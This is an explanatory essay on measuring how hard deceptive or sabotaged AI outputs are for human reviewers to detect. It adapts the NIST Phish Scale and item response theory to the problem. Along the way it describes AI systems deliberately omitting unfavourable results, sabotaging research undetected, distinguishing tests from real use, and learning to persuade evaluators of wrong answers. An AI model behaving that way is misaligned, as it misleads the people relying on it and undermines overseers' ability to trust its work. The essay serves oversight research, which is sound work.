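# Grading how hard AI deception is for human overseers to detect

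## What detection difficulty means and why overseers want it graded

People who rely on AI systems for serious work usually have someone review at least part of the output. Besides mistakes, some reviewers look for output that misleads its reader on purpose, or for poor work that the system presents as good. Detection difficulty is the likelihood that a given kind of reviewer, working under given conditions, will miss what is wrong with such output.

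A team can test its reviewers by planting deceptive outputs among ordinary ones and counting how many they catch, but the result is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the deceptions were to detect. An 80% catch rate could come from skilled reviewers facing subtle deceptions or mediocre reviewers facing clumsy ones. The team also can't sensibly compare that rate with another team's 60% on different items.

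Organisations that train their staff against phishing (fraudulent emails that try to get the recipient to open a malicious link or hand over a password) met this problem years ago. Trainers send simulated phishing emails to colleagues and record the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link or attachment. Security chiefs like to see it fall. *A Phish Scale* (Steves, Greene and Theofanos, 2019), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), pointed out that a low rate need not mean the training worked. The email may have been too easy to spot, irrelevant to most of the staff, or too much like an earlier one. Click rates in seven exercises at NIST ranged from 8.7% to 49.3%. Five of these exercises went to groups of about 70 people in a unit that dealt with finance and administration, and their rates still ranged from 9.1% to 49.3%. A few clicks can move the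 rate by several points in groups that small, but they can't explain a 40-point range.

Their answer was a scale for grading in advance how hard each email is to detect, so that each click rate is reported with the email's difficulty. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent scale for AI outputs, and it is unclear whether the phishing methods would work for them.

The question of how hard AI deception is to detect has become more pressing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that safety testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use. It also found that models that behaved deceptively in laboratory settings still typically failed in basic ways or gave themselves away. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes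 (2026), writing for the evaluation group METR, agreed with the AI company Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against human intentions was low. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

A developer that says its reviewers would notice problems should also say what kind of problems it tested them on and how hard those were to spot. There is currently no standard format for reporting this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observed that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify.

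### Deception, sabotage and honest error

Suppose an AI system summarises a 120-page technical report on a new pump for a manager who has to decide whether to buy it. The report describes twelve tests. Eleven went well, but in the other, a seal leaked at high temperature. The summary fills a page, and every sentence is true, but it does not mention the leak.

A deceptive output is an AI output that tends to give its reader a false belief and was produced for that purpose. The pump summary is deceptive if the system left out the leak so that the manager would think the pump had passed everything. A sabotaged output is AI work that was deliberately made worse or more misleading but is presented as sound. If the system's job was to help screen pumps for safety, and it left out the leak to spoil the screening, the summary is sabotage. It would probably also be deceptive, since spoiled work does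 little damage unless somebody believes it. The omission is an honest error if the system had neither purpose and left out the leak only because the summary had to fit on one page.

Bengio and colleagues define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal. They define such capabilities by observable outputs and effects, without assuming that the system is conscious. On that reading, the evidence for deception is a pattern. A single omission in one summary cannot show a pattern, but there is reason for suspicion if a system's summaries repeatedly omit unfavourable results and never omit favourable ones. They define hallucination without reference to a goal, as inaccurate or misleading information that a system presents as factual.

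Anyone who runs a detection study has to make these distinctions for the participants. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 auditors to tell sabotaged experiments from honest ones, with a human researcher standing in for a future AI saboteur. They defined sabotage as any deliberate action that would lead the experiment to an incorrect main result, such as selectively omitting results. They did not count messy work, mistakes that the researcher had corrected in time, or smaller, reasonable errors that did not change the main conclusion. By this standard, the pump summary is sabotage only if the leak matters to the decision to buy and the omission was deliberate.

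Reviewers cannot tell from the text alone whether it was deliberate. Deception, sabotage or a tight word limit could each produce the same summary, and a reviewer usually sees little or nothing of how it was produced. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the same problem holds back automated detection. Testing a detector requires examples that can be confidently labelled deceptive or honest, and in their view researchers do not yet have them.

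Planting the bad items yourself solves half of this problem. Shenoy and colleagues had their saboteur describe each sabotage, and used those descriptions as the answer key. But the outputs that a team assumes are sound may contain unintentional errors. If a reviewer correctly flags one, the scoring counts this as a false alarm.

Some cases are hard to classify as deception or not, even when their full history is known. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. Nobody had set out to fool the evaluators, yet the training favoured whatever persuaded them. Whether that amounts to deception depends on how strictly one defines "purpose". The question matters less for grading difficulty, because the evaluators faced the same convincing wrong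 answers either way.

A study should say what it wants its reviewers to detect. Concluding that the system left the leak out of the summary on purpose is much harder than noticing that the leak is missing, and it may be impossible from a single summary.

### Difficult for whom

An engineer who ran the high-temperature test would spot the omission in the pump summary within seconds, but a manager who has never opened the full report has nothing to compare the summary with. The same omission is harder for the manager to detect, so a difficulty grade based on the text alone is incomplete.

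Steves and colleagues built this into their scale, which rates difficulty "with respect to a target audience". Their example is an email about an unpaid invoice. Staff who don't handle invoices tend to notice its suspicious features, while staff whose job is to pay invoices tend to notice what makes it convincing and discount or ignore the rest. The same cue, meaning an observable feature of an item that could tip off a reviewer, can therefore alarm one person and reassure another.

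Detection also depends on the conditions of review. The manager is more likely to catch the omission with the full report and a free afternoon than with ten minutes between meetings. Expectations probably matter as much as time. A manager who has read forty good summaries from the same system may have developed automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny. Someone who knows that half the summaries are bad will read more carefully. In the sabotage study, Shenoy and colleagues told the auditors that each case had a 50% chance of being sabotaged, and gave them 90 minutes of working time, AI assistance and the means to rerun the experiments. Few people who check AI work in an ordinary job have any of these advantages.

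Difficulty also depends on the item itself, and items differ a good deal even when the instructions and time limit stay fixed. The saboteur in that study introduced 33 flaws. Only two were identified at least in part by every auditor who encountered them, while 16 were missed completely by every auditor. Each flaw had only three to six audits, so the figures for any single flaw are rough, but the spread across flaws is wide.

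A usable statement of difficulty, then, names all the parties. For the running example it might go: managers without engineering training, with ten minutes and no access to the full report, miss the omission nine times in ten. (The number is invented.)

### Hit rates, false alarms and AUROC

The 80% in the opening example is a hit rate, the share of bad items that reviewers flag. It leaves out the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items they also flag. In a hypothetical example, three reviewers each read 100 summaries, of which 50 omit an important result and 50 are sound.

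| Reviewer | Bad summaries flagged (of 50) | Sound summaries flagged (of 50) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 80% | 20% |
| B | 40 | 35 | 80% | 70% |
| C | 50 | 50 | 100% | 100% |

Overseers A and B both caught 80% of the bad summaries. A can tell good summaries from bad ones fairly well, whereas B is suspicious of nearly everything and only slightly more suspicious of the bad ones. Overseer C flags every summary without reading it and has a perfect hit rate, because hit rates don't count good summaries flagged by mistake. Click rates in phishing exercises have a similar flaw. They count only responses to fake phishing emails, so an employee who never opens any email gets a perfect score.

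A hit rate also depends on how suspicious a reviewer must be before a case counts as flagged. The auditors in the sabotage study rated each case's likelihood of being sabotaged from 0 to 100%. When Shenoy and colleagues set the threshold at 54%, the auditors caught 51% of the sabotaged cases and falsely flagged 31% of the honest ones. At a threshold of 30%, they caught 82% and falsely flagged 73%. A team could therefore use the same judgements from the same auditors to report truthfully that its reviewers catch about half of all sabotage, or more than four-fifths.

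Researchers often use a measure that does not depend on where the line falls. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad item gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(bad item rated higher) + ½ × P(tie)

Say a reviewer rates three bad summaries 90, 60 and 30, and three sound ones 50, 40 and 20. That makes nine possible pairs of one bad and one sound summary. The summaries rated 90 and 60 each beat all three sound ones, and the one rated 30 beats only the one rated 20. The bad summary wins seven pairs of the nine, for an AUROC of about 0.78. A reviewer who separates the two groups perfectly scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average. Reviewer C, who gives every summary the same top rating, ties every pair and also scores 0.5, which is a much fairer verdict than a hit rate of 100%. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver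 operating characteristic curve". The curve plots hit rate against false-alarm rate as the line moves, and the area beneath it equals the probability just described.)

The auditors of sabotaged research scored 0.59, with an uncertainty range of 0.37 to 0.77, so they may have done no better than guessing. Their score rose from 0.51 after half an hour to 0.59 after an hour and a half, but chance could easily produce a rise of that size, so we can't tell from the study how much the extra hour helped.

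AUROC is also limited because it doesn't account for how rare bad items are. If reviewer A, the best of the three in the table, checked 1,000 summaries of which only 10 were bad, A would catch 8 of them but also flag 198 of the 990 sound ones, so about 4% of A's flags would be correct. Shenoy and colleagues did the same calculation for their auditors and found that if 1% of real cases involved sabotage, about 1.6% of the flagged cases would be genuine.

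A bigger limit here is that AUROC normally describes a whole batch of items, while a difficulty grade has to describe one. The obvious measure for a single item is the miss rate, the share of reviewers who fail to flag it, but this again depends on where each reviewer draws the line. If reviewers like C did all the judging, every item would look easy. We therefore need to know something about the reviewers to judge an item's difficulty from its miss rate. Item response theory, a family of statistical models, deals with part of this problem by estimating people's ability and items' difficulty together.

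### Graders and reviewers

A grader, who may be a person or a model, assigns an output a difficulty grade before any reviewer judges whether it is deceptive or sabotaged. In a phishing exercise, the trainer is the grader and the staff who receive the email are the reviewers.

An item's difficulty can be graded in advance or inferred afterward from how many reviewers missed it. Steves and colleagues accept that click rates allow such an inference, but they wanted a rating that a trainer could have beforehand. Advance grades are also practical for AI outputs, because a reliable miss rate takes many reviewers per item and their time is expensive. The logical reason for them seems stronger. A grade from someone who has not seen the results is a prediction that can turn out wrong, but if "hard" just means "often missed", a team that blames a poor catch rate on hard items has explained nothing.

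The drawback is that the grader already knows the answer. Steves and colleagues used what they call "extremely careful scrutiny" to count the cues in their emails, and warned that most email users would not notice them all. The grader in the sabotage study knew even more, because the grader was the saboteur, who rated each piece of finished work from 0 to 4 for how easily an auditor would detect the sabotage in it. A grader of the pump summary also knows about the leaking seal from the start, and has to estimate how the page reads to a manager who has never heard of it.

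## How the NIST Phish Scale grades an email, and how well it works

A grader using the Phish Scale first counts an email's cues and then rates its premise alignment, meaning how well the email's story fits the work and circumstances of the recipients. A table converts the two results into a grade. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) gives trainers the rules and a worksheet.

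### Counting cues

The 23 cues fall into five types.

| Type | What the grader looks for |
|---|---|
| Errors (2 cues) | Mistakes in spelling or grammar; contradictions within the email |
| Technical indicators (4) | An attachment; a display name that hides the real sender; link text that hides where the link leads; a web domain resembling a familiar one |
| Visual presentation (4) | Missing branding; fake or outdated logos; amateurish design; padlocks and other security icons |
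| Language and content (7) | Legal wording; irrelevant detail; requests for sensitive information; urgency; threats; an impersonal greeting or none; missing details about the signer |
| Common tactics (6) | Appeals to help others; offers too good to be true; something special for this recipient; limited-time offers; imitation of a work process; posing as a friend, colleague or authority |

Graders count every instance of a cue, so three spelling mistakes and two grammatical ones make five cues. A single feature can also count under two headings. If the visible text of a link misspells NIST's web address and the link leads to another department's site, the grader records both a spelling error and a disguised link. One to eight cues put an email in the "few" category, nine to 14 in "some", and 15 or more in "many". The scale rates emails with fewer cues as harder to detect because each cue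 gives the reader another chance to notice something wrong.

The worksheet doesn't quite follow the counting rule. It has 27 questions because it splits some of the 23 cues in two. Nine are yes-or-no questions, so each adds at most one cue however often the feature appears, while the other 18 count every appearance. The guide is also inconsistent about attachments. Its counting criteria specify a potentially dangerous attachment, but its longer description of the same cue covers attachments of any type, including images and PDFs. Two careful trainers could therefore count eight and nine cues in the same email, and a difference of one cue can change the grade.

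### Rating the premise

For premise alignment, the grader scores five elements at 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. A score of 0 means the element doesn't apply to the recipients at all, and 8 means it applies extremely well.

1. The email imitates a process or practice at the recipients' workplace. A notice about a missed chat message scores high where such notices normally come by email, and low where an app delivers them.
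2. The premise is relevant to their jobs. A late-payment notice scores high in a finance department. If it suits only a few of the recipients, it gets a middling score.
3. It fits current events, at work or outside. An invitation to the office winter party scores low in midsummer.
4. It makes people worry about what will happen if they don't click. A possible leak of health records scores higher than a missed message.
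5. The recipients have had training or warnings that would help them see through it.

The first four elements make an email harder to detect and the fifth makes it easier, which gives the formula:

Premise alignment = element 1 + element 2 + element 3 + element 4 − element 5

The result can range from −8 to 32. Alignment is weak at 10 or below, medium from 11 to 17, and strong at 18 or above. Since every score is even, only totals of 12, 14 and 16 count as medium. Scoring each of the first four elements one step higher would raise an email from 10 to 18, and so from weak to strong alignment.

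Dawkins and Jacobs want the grader to know the recipients' work culture and responsibilities. They advise trainers to adapt the method to their own organisation but apply it consistently across emails.

### From two ratings to one grade

| | Strong alignment | Medium alignment | Weak alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few cues (1–8)** | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| **Some cues (9–14)** | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
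| **Many cues (15 or more)** | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

Steves and colleagues weighted the table towards the difficult ratings in 2019 because they had found in earlier research that alignment influences people more than cues do. They also avoided calling any category "easy", reasoning that almost any premise will fit at least a few recipients, who may then find the email hard to detect.

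In one of NIST's own exercises, an email that appeared to come from a fellow employee called Jill Preston asked the recipient to pay an attached invoice. Steves and colleagues found eight cues, just within the "few" category: a language error, a mismatch between the file type mentioned and the one attached, the attachment itself, a display name that hid the real sender, a familiar-looking domain, time pressure, the imitation of a work process, and the sender's pose as a colleague.

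The rating of high alignment predates the five-element formula, so the scores here are only an illustration. The recipients worked in a unit that handled invoices, so the email might get 8 for imitating a workplace process and 6 for relevance, because only part of the unit paid invoices. A real unpaid invoice had recently caused concern there, which might be worth 4 for current events. Worry about not responding might add 6, and a little previous training might subtract 2, for a total of 22. That total counts as strong alignment, and the email is rated very difficult to detect.

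A ninth cue would not change this grade, because "some" cues with strong alignment also gives "very difficult". If the same email went to a unit that rarely deals with invoices, its alignment might be only 14. With eight cues it would still be very difficult, but one more typing error would make it moderately difficult, and the trainer could then add 30 more without changing the grade again. Any scale with cut-offs will sometimes give nearly identical items different grades, but here, at medium alignment, the number of cues affects the grade only at the step from eight to nine.

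### The seven exercises behind the scale

Steves and colleagues applied the original version to their seven NIST exercises.

| Exercise | Cues | Alignment | Grade | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety notice from the director's "Gmail" | 7 | High | Very difficult | 49.3% |
| Warning about web browsing ("weblogs") | 14 | High | Very difficult | 43.8% |
| Unpaid invoice | 8 | High | Very difficult | 20.5% |
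| New voicemail | 11 | Medium | Moderately difficult | 11.6% |
| Valentine e-card | 13 | Low | Moderately to least difficult | 11.0% |
| Order confirmation | 18 | Medium | Moderately difficult | 9.1% |
| Compromised security token | 12 | Medium | Moderately difficult | 8.7% |

(The fractions printed beside the Gmail and weblogs percentages have each other's group sizes as denominators, so those two rates may be the wrong way round. Both are above 40% either way.)

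More than 20% of recipients clicked in each of the three emails rated "very difficult", and fewer than 12% did in each of the others. These results fit the scale, but they can't count as a test of it, because Steves and colleagues used the same click rates to set the boundaries of the cue categories. They also rated alignment after the exercises, and for the voicemail email they drew on survey feedback about it. They are open about this and call the work exploratory.

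The cue counts also contribute very little to the result. Alignment alone separates the three emails with high click rates from the other four. Among those three, the email with 14 cues drew more than twice as many clicks as the one with eight. The Valentine email had low alignment but drew slightly more clicks than two medium-alignment emails, though these rates are all close together.

The weblogs email is the most awkward case. It told recipients that a filter had caught their computers visiting restricted websites, that disciplinary action might follow, and that they should log in immediately to review the evidence. It has 14 cues, the most an email can have and still count as "some". One more cue would have put it in "many" and lowered its grade to "moderately difficult", even though more than two-fifths of recipients clicked. Steves and colleagues noticed this and suggested that the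 threat of losing one's job might have outweighed the cues.

The order confirmation shows a different weakness of counting cues. Six of its 18 cues are disguised links, but a reader who doesn't check where the first link leads probably won't check the other five. The extra links therefore raise the count but probably don't make the deception much easier to detect. Counting each kind of cue only once would reduce the total from 18 to 11.

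A click also may not show that somebody was deceived. The security token email led to a page that asked for login details. Of the 439 people who clicked, 107 entered something (24.4% of clickers and 2.1% of all recipients). The rest may have become suspicious on the second page, or they may have clicked out of curiosity. Everyone judges the Phish Scale against click rates, so any doubt about what clicks measure also applies to the grades.

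Based on conversations with security chiefs, Steves and colleagues expected more than 20% of recipients to click on very difficult emails, between about 9% and 20% on moderately difficult ones, and less than 9% on the least difficult ones. The security token email, at 8.7%, fell outside the range for its grade, and the invoice email was barely inside its range. No email received the lowest grade outright, so the exercises provide no evidence about that end of the scale.

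The scale's developers listed five limitations. The list of cues was incomplete, the count ignored how noticeable each cue was, there was no formula for alignment, the cut-offs needed more data, and so did the scale as a whole. By the 2023 guide, the scale had the five-element formula, including the element for worry about consequences, which the weblogs email had suggested was needed. The guide keeps the 23 cues, weights them equally, and leaves the cut-offs and grade table unchanged from 2019, except that it renames high and low alignment "strong" and "weak".

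### Features that count in both directions

The scale has a design flaw that more data won't fix. It counts imitating a work process as one of the 23 cues, which lowers an email's rated detection difficulty, and also as the first element of premise alignment, which raises it.

Several other features have this double role. An email that poses as a message from a colleague gains a cue, but Dawkins and Jacobs also tell graders to raise the relevance score when recipients know the apparent sender. The same goes for a domain that resembles the organisation's own. The lookalike domain counts as a cue only if recipients would recognise it as familiar and legitimate, which is what would make it convincing. Threats add cues, with no limit on the worksheet, and also increase the worry about not clicking, which element 4 measures. Time pressure arguably does both.

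The two effects will often roughly cancel out, but they can also produce perverse results. For example, an email with eight cues and an alignment of 14 is rated very difficult. If the trainer tries to make it more convincing by signing it with the name of a well-known colleague, that adds a ninth cue and raises the relevance score by one step. The alignment rises to 16, which is still in the medium band, so the improved email is rated only moderately difficult.

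Half of the 14 cues in the weblogs email are of this kind: three threats, time pressure, a familiar-looking domain, an imitation of an official process and a sender posing as an authority. A fourth threat would have lowered the email's difficulty grade, even though the threats were probably a large part of why people clicked.

The overlap is partly deliberate. Steves and colleagues chose to use "cue" for any characteristic of a phishing message, whether it puts readers off or draws them in, and Dawkins and Jacobs define it the same way. That is a reasonable description of how people read email, but a simple count of cues can only move the grade in one direction, so the scale treats every lure as a warning sign.

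An obvious fix is to leave the five double-acting cues out of the count and let premise alignment account for them. The original exercises can't show whether this would be an improvement, because all seven emails keep their grades if we subtract all five cues from the published counts and leave the cut-offs unchanged. Still, a scale for AI outputs would have no reason to copy the overlap, and could count only the features that ought to make a reviewer suspicious.

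### A field test on 12,511 employees

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, report what they call the first large-scale validation of the scale. They worked with an American financial technology company, which randomly assigned employees to training videos, videos followed by interactive exercises, or no training until after the study. Each employee then received one simulated phishing email. Two of the company's security staff had independently rated the emails using NIST's guide, and a third helped resolve disagreements.

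| Label | Emails sent | Click rate (p) | Variance, p × (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5,721 | 7.0% | 0.065 |
| Medium | 2,279 | 8.7% | 0.079 |
| Hard | 4,511 | 15.0% | 0.128 |

People clicked on hard emails about twice as often as on easy ones. But Rozema and Davis also report an eta squared of 0.007 for difficulty, which means the labels explained less than 1% of the variation in who clicked.

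Both findings can be true because each employee either clicked or didn't. If we write a click as 1 and no click as 0, the variance of the outcome is p × (1 − p), where p is the click rate. For all the employees together, p is about 0.102 and the variance is 0.0916. Within the three groups, the variances in the table average 0.0902 once we weight them by group size. Knowing the label therefore removes only 0.0014 of the original 0.0916, or about 1.5%. (This is twice the published figure, perhaps because the published analysis also took account of training. It is tiny in either case.)

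Nearly all of the variation in clicking is between people who received emails with the same label. Among those who got a hard email, 85% didn't click, and the label doesn't predict who the other 15% will be. When most people don't click, no realistic difference between emails can explain much of the variation. For example, if half the staff received emails with a 5% click rate and the other half received emails with a 15% rate, the difference would account for less than 3% of the variance.

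A low eta squared isn't much of a criticism of the scale, because the grade is meant to help trainers explain why one exercise had a higher click rate than another, not predict which employee will click. To judge how well it does that, we need to know how much click rates vary among emails with the same grade. The label would be very informative if every hard email had a click rate between 13% and 17%, but if the rates ranged from 3% to 40%, knowing that an email was hard would do little to help a trainer explain a 30% click rate.

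Rozema and Davis list each email's cue count and alignment score in an appendix but don't publish its click rate. In NIST's seven exercises, click rates for "very difficult" emails ranged from 20.5% to 49.3%.

The small number of emails also weakens the statistical evidence. The effect of difficulty is highly significant (p < 0.001), but the test treats the responses of thousands of employees as independent, even though many of them were reacting to the same email. The paper mentions 19 emails in the text but lists 18 in the appendix (eight easy, three medium and seven hard). One or two unusually tempting emails in the hard group could have produced much of the effect.

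The difficulty labels also don't follow NIST's rules, which is a more basic problem with counting this as a validation. Rozema and Davis describe the easy emails as having many cues and low alignment, and the hard ones as having few cues and high alignment. According to the appendix, all 18 emails had between 13 and 18 cues, so NIST's guide would not put any of them in the "few" category. Half of the easy emails received the top score for alignment.

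Applying NIST's table to the listed scores gives very different grades from Rozema and Davis's labels. Thirteen of the 18 emails come out as moderately difficult, including all three labeled medium, and one falls between moderately and least difficult. A notice about an undelivered email and a request from the marketing department come out as very difficult, but Rozema and Davis label both easy. The two that come out as least difficult are vague warnings about security vulnerabilities, and both are labeled hard. Two emails with attachments have identical scores (14 cues and moderate alignment), yet one is labeled easy and the other hard.

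The doubled click rate therefore suggests that somebody involved could tell which emails people would click on, but it is not evidence for NIST's cut-offs or its table. That may have been the company's security staff or the training vendor, whose library supplied the emails along with preliminary difficulty ratings. If the labels were fixed before the emails went out, as the design implies, the result is still encouraging for grading difficulty in advance in general. Experienced people may be better at judging difficulty than the formula they were given. However, Rozema and Davis found it harder than expected to rate alignment for thousands of employees in different roles, a difficulty that Steves and colleagues had predicted for large audiences.

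### Training as part of the grade

In Rozema and Davis's study, training made no significant difference to how often people clicked (p = 0.450). This casts some doubt on the fifth element of premise alignment, which lets a grader subtract up to eight points if the recipients have been trained. Dawkins and Jacobs do warn that people find it hard to apply their training to new cases, and they ask graders to score this element with care.

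The fifth element would be a problem even if training worked well. Suppose a unit receives an email with ten cues and an alignment of 22, which makes it very difficult. The company then trains the unit thoroughly, and the score for the fifth element rises from 2 to 8. This lowers the same email's alignment to 16 and its grade to moderately difficult. If fewer people click the next time, the grade is supposed to help the trainer see the improvement, but because the grade has also fallen, the drop in clicks looks like the result of an easier email.

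This would defeat the purpose of grading for a team that wants to know whether its reviewers are getting better at catching bad AI outputs. The team could record the reviewers' training separately and grade each item for a fixed kind of reviewer, such as managers with no training in the task. The grade would then stay the same when a particular group took a course.

Separating hard emails from easy ones can also reveal effects that an overall average hides. In Rozema and Davis's data, training seemed to help more on hard emails than on easy ones, by nine to ten percentage points. On easy emails, trained employees seemed to click slightly more than untrained ones. The evidence is shaky, since the untrained group had only 462 members and Rozema and Davis treat the overall interaction between training and difficulty as marginal. The vendor had also written both the lessons and the emails, so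 trained employees may have been recognising its style.

### Learning the grade from clicks

Another approach is to learn what makes an email difficult from past click rates. Sutter, Bozkir and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding the Hook*, ran 144 phishing simulations with 31,940 people over a year. They used the results to train a machine-learning model that classifies an email as easy, medium or difficult based on its content. Trainers can still grade an email before sending it, but nobody has to decide by hand how much a spelling mistake or a threat should count.

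The model's best accuracy was 68% on emails held back from its training, compared with the one third that guessing would get right if the three levels were equally common. Sutter and colleagues report that it had significant benefits over traditional rule-based methods. They also found that one of the most important factors was how well an email's content matched the recipient's workplace. This agrees with NIST's exercises, where alignment accounted for nearly all of the scale's predictive power, so premise alignment seems the more promising half of the Phish Scale to carry over to other settings.

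They attribute the model's limited accuracy to a lack of data. The data covered almost 32,000 participants but only 144 simulations, and a model that grades emails has to learn from differences between emails. Adding another 30,000 people would make each click rate more precise but would not give the model any new kinds of email to learn from. Anyone who wants to learn difficulty grades for AI outputs will likewise need a large variety of deceptive outputs, as well as enough reviewers to judge each one.

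Sutter and colleagues also considered avoiding grading altogether by sending everybody the same email. They think this can work in a small group whose members expect similar emails. In a large organisation, the same email will match some people's routines and be irrelevant to others, so its difficulty will vary from person to person.

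## Estimating difficulty from who misses what

A flaw's miss rate depends on the reviewers as well as the flaw, and exams have the same problem. *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory* (2010) explains that the older approach to testing defines a question's difficulty as the share of one particular group who answer it correctly. A low share can therefore mean that the question is hard or that the class is weak.

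Item response theory (IRT) replaces that percentage with estimates of each person's ability and the difficulty of each question, or item. Analysts estimate abilities and difficulties together from the record of who answered which items correctly. In AI oversight, the reviewers would be the test-takers and the AI's outputs would be the items, with flagging a bad output counted as a correct answer.

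### Separating the item from the reviewer

The simplest IRT model is the Rasch model, which dates from 1960:

P(detect) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, in units called logits. A reviewer whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of detecting the flaw. The chance is 73% if the reviewer's ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 88% if it is two units above. Because the chance depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, the scale's zero point is arbitrary, and analysts usually set it at the average person's ability.

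Two invented summaries, X and Y, illustrate how the data can separate the effects of items from those of people. X has a difficulty of −1 and Y has a difficulty of 1.

| Reviewer | Catches X | Catches Y | Catches only X | Catches only Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability 0 | 73% | 27% | 53.4% | 7.2% |
| Ability 2 | 95% | 73% | 25.6% | 3.5% |

The catch rates for summaries X and Y depend heavily on who reviews them. But among reviewers who catch exactly one of the two, about 88% catch X, whether their ability is 0 or 2. That share depends only on the difference in difficulty between the summaries. A team could therefore estimate the difference from strong or weak reviewers and get the same answer, as long as each reviewer judges both summaries.

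This only works if a single ability can describe each reviewer. An engineer may easily notice that the pump summary omits the seal leak but struggle with a misleading set of accounts, while the reverse may be true for an accountant. The order of difficulty then differs between the two groups, so no single scale fits both.

Specialists describe this limitation very differently. *Face Identification Proficiency Test Designed Using Item Response Theory* (2021) lists as an advantage of IRT that item difficulties don't depend on the sample of participants. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object that the results of such methods depend strongly on which AI systems and benchmarks the analyst uses. The mathematics does imply that difficulties are independent of the sample if the model is right, but the objection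 is a fair warning about what happens when it isn't. The physics-test paper sensibly advises calibrating items on a large sample that represents the people who will later take the test.

### How sharply an item separates reviewers

Under the Rasch model, success rises with ability at the same rate on every item. The two-parameter model lets the rate vary by adding a discrimination, *a*, for each item:

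P(detect) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Suppose a flaw has a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 1. For a reviewer of ability 0, the exponent is −1.5 × (0 − 1) = 1.5. Since exp(1.5) is about 4.48, the chance of detection is 1/5.48, or 18%. For a reviewer of ability 2, the exponent is −1.5, and the chance is 82%.

A second flaw might have the same difficulty but a discrimination of only 0.5. The weaker reviewer would catch it 38% of the time and the stronger one 62%. Perhaps finding it depends mostly on whether the reviewer happens to open a certain appendix, which has little to do with skill.

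This complicates giving each output a single grade. The weaker reviewer is less likely to catch the first flaw than the second (18% against 38%), while the stronger reviewer is more likely to (82% against 62%), even though both flaws have the same difficulty of 1. A grade would have to include the reviewer's ability as well as the item's difficulty, or else cover only items with similar discriminations.

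### Putting cues and fit into the model

So far, the analyst learns an output's difficulty only after a group of reviewers has judged it. Smits and Moore, in *Latent item predictors with fixed effects*, class the Rasch model as descriptive, since it gives each item its own difficulty without accounting for it. They contrast it with the linear logistic test model (LLTM), which Fischer introduced in 1973 and which explains difficulty by the properties of the items. For AI outputs, the properties could be the number of cues and the contextual fit, meaning how well an output matches what its reviewer expects:

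difficulty = base + (cue weight × cues) + (fit weight × fit) + error

Fischer's original model had no error term, so two items with the same features had to be equally difficult, which is implausible for AI outputs. Later versions add an error term to account for differences in difficulty that the features don't explain.

Here are two invented items. Both use a base of 0.5, weights of −0.4 for each cue and 0.25 for each point of fit (on a scale from 0 to 8), and a discrimination of 1.

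| | Pump summary | Sales forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | 1 | 4 |
| Contextual fit | 6 | 2 |
| Predicted difficulty | 0.5 − 0.4 + 1.5 = 1.6 | 0.5 − 1.6 + 0.5 = −0.6 |
| Predicted detection at ability 0 | 17% | 65% |
| Difficulty found with real reviewers | 2.3 | −0.8 |
| Detection at ability 0, on that difficulty | 9% | 69% |
| Error | 0.7 | −0.2 |

The features put the two items in the right order but underestimate the difficulty of the pump summary, which average reviewers catch about half as often as predicted. A large positive error like this is a reason to re-examine the item, since it may share a trait with other unexpectedly hard items that is missing from the feature list.

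The equation combines the two phishing methods from the previous section. The features come from the Phish Scale, and the weights come from the results, as in the machine-learning model that Sutter and colleagues trained on click rates. Unlike their model, IRT also has a term for each person.

It also makes several of the Phish Scale's assumptions testable. NIST counts every cue equally, so an analyst can fit one model with a single weight for all cues and another with a separate weight for each, then check whether the second predicts new items better. Threats could have a positive weight. The analyst can also test whether cues matter less when fit is strong, as NIST's grade table implies, by adding a term that multiplies cues by fit.

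The spread of the prediction errors shows how much to trust a grade. If their standard deviation is 0.7, about two-thirds of outputs with a predicted difficulty of 1.6 would have a true difficulty between 0.9 and 2.3. An average reviewer's chance of catching those outputs would range from 29% down to 9%. The fintech field test lacked a figure for this spread.

Predicting difficulty from features already works for tests of AI systems. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics for rating what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, and had a language model apply them to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The ratings predicted which questions each of 15 language models would get right better than less interpretable methods did, especially on unfamiliar tasks. One rubric rates volume, because ten simple additions graded as a single question are harder than one addition,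 even though each takes no more reasoning. For a similar reason, the same flaw is probably harder to find in a 40-page output than in a one-page output.

### What click data can calibrate

Companies that run phishing exercises already record who clicked on which emails, and those records would be a convenient source for calibrating an IRT model. Nobody appears to have published such a calibration, and one obstacle is the way the exercises are usually designed.

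In the fintech field test, each employee received a single email. If emails are assigned at random, the groups are alike on average, and a difference in click rates reflects the emails. But one response per person can't show how well an email discriminates between people. Suppose 20% of recipients click. Every employee may have had a 20% chance of clicking, in which case the email doesn't discriminate at all, or one-fifth of them may have been certain to click and the rest certain not to, in which case it discriminates perfectly. A second email of the same kind would distinguish these cases, because 4% of people would click on both emails in the first case and 20% in the second.

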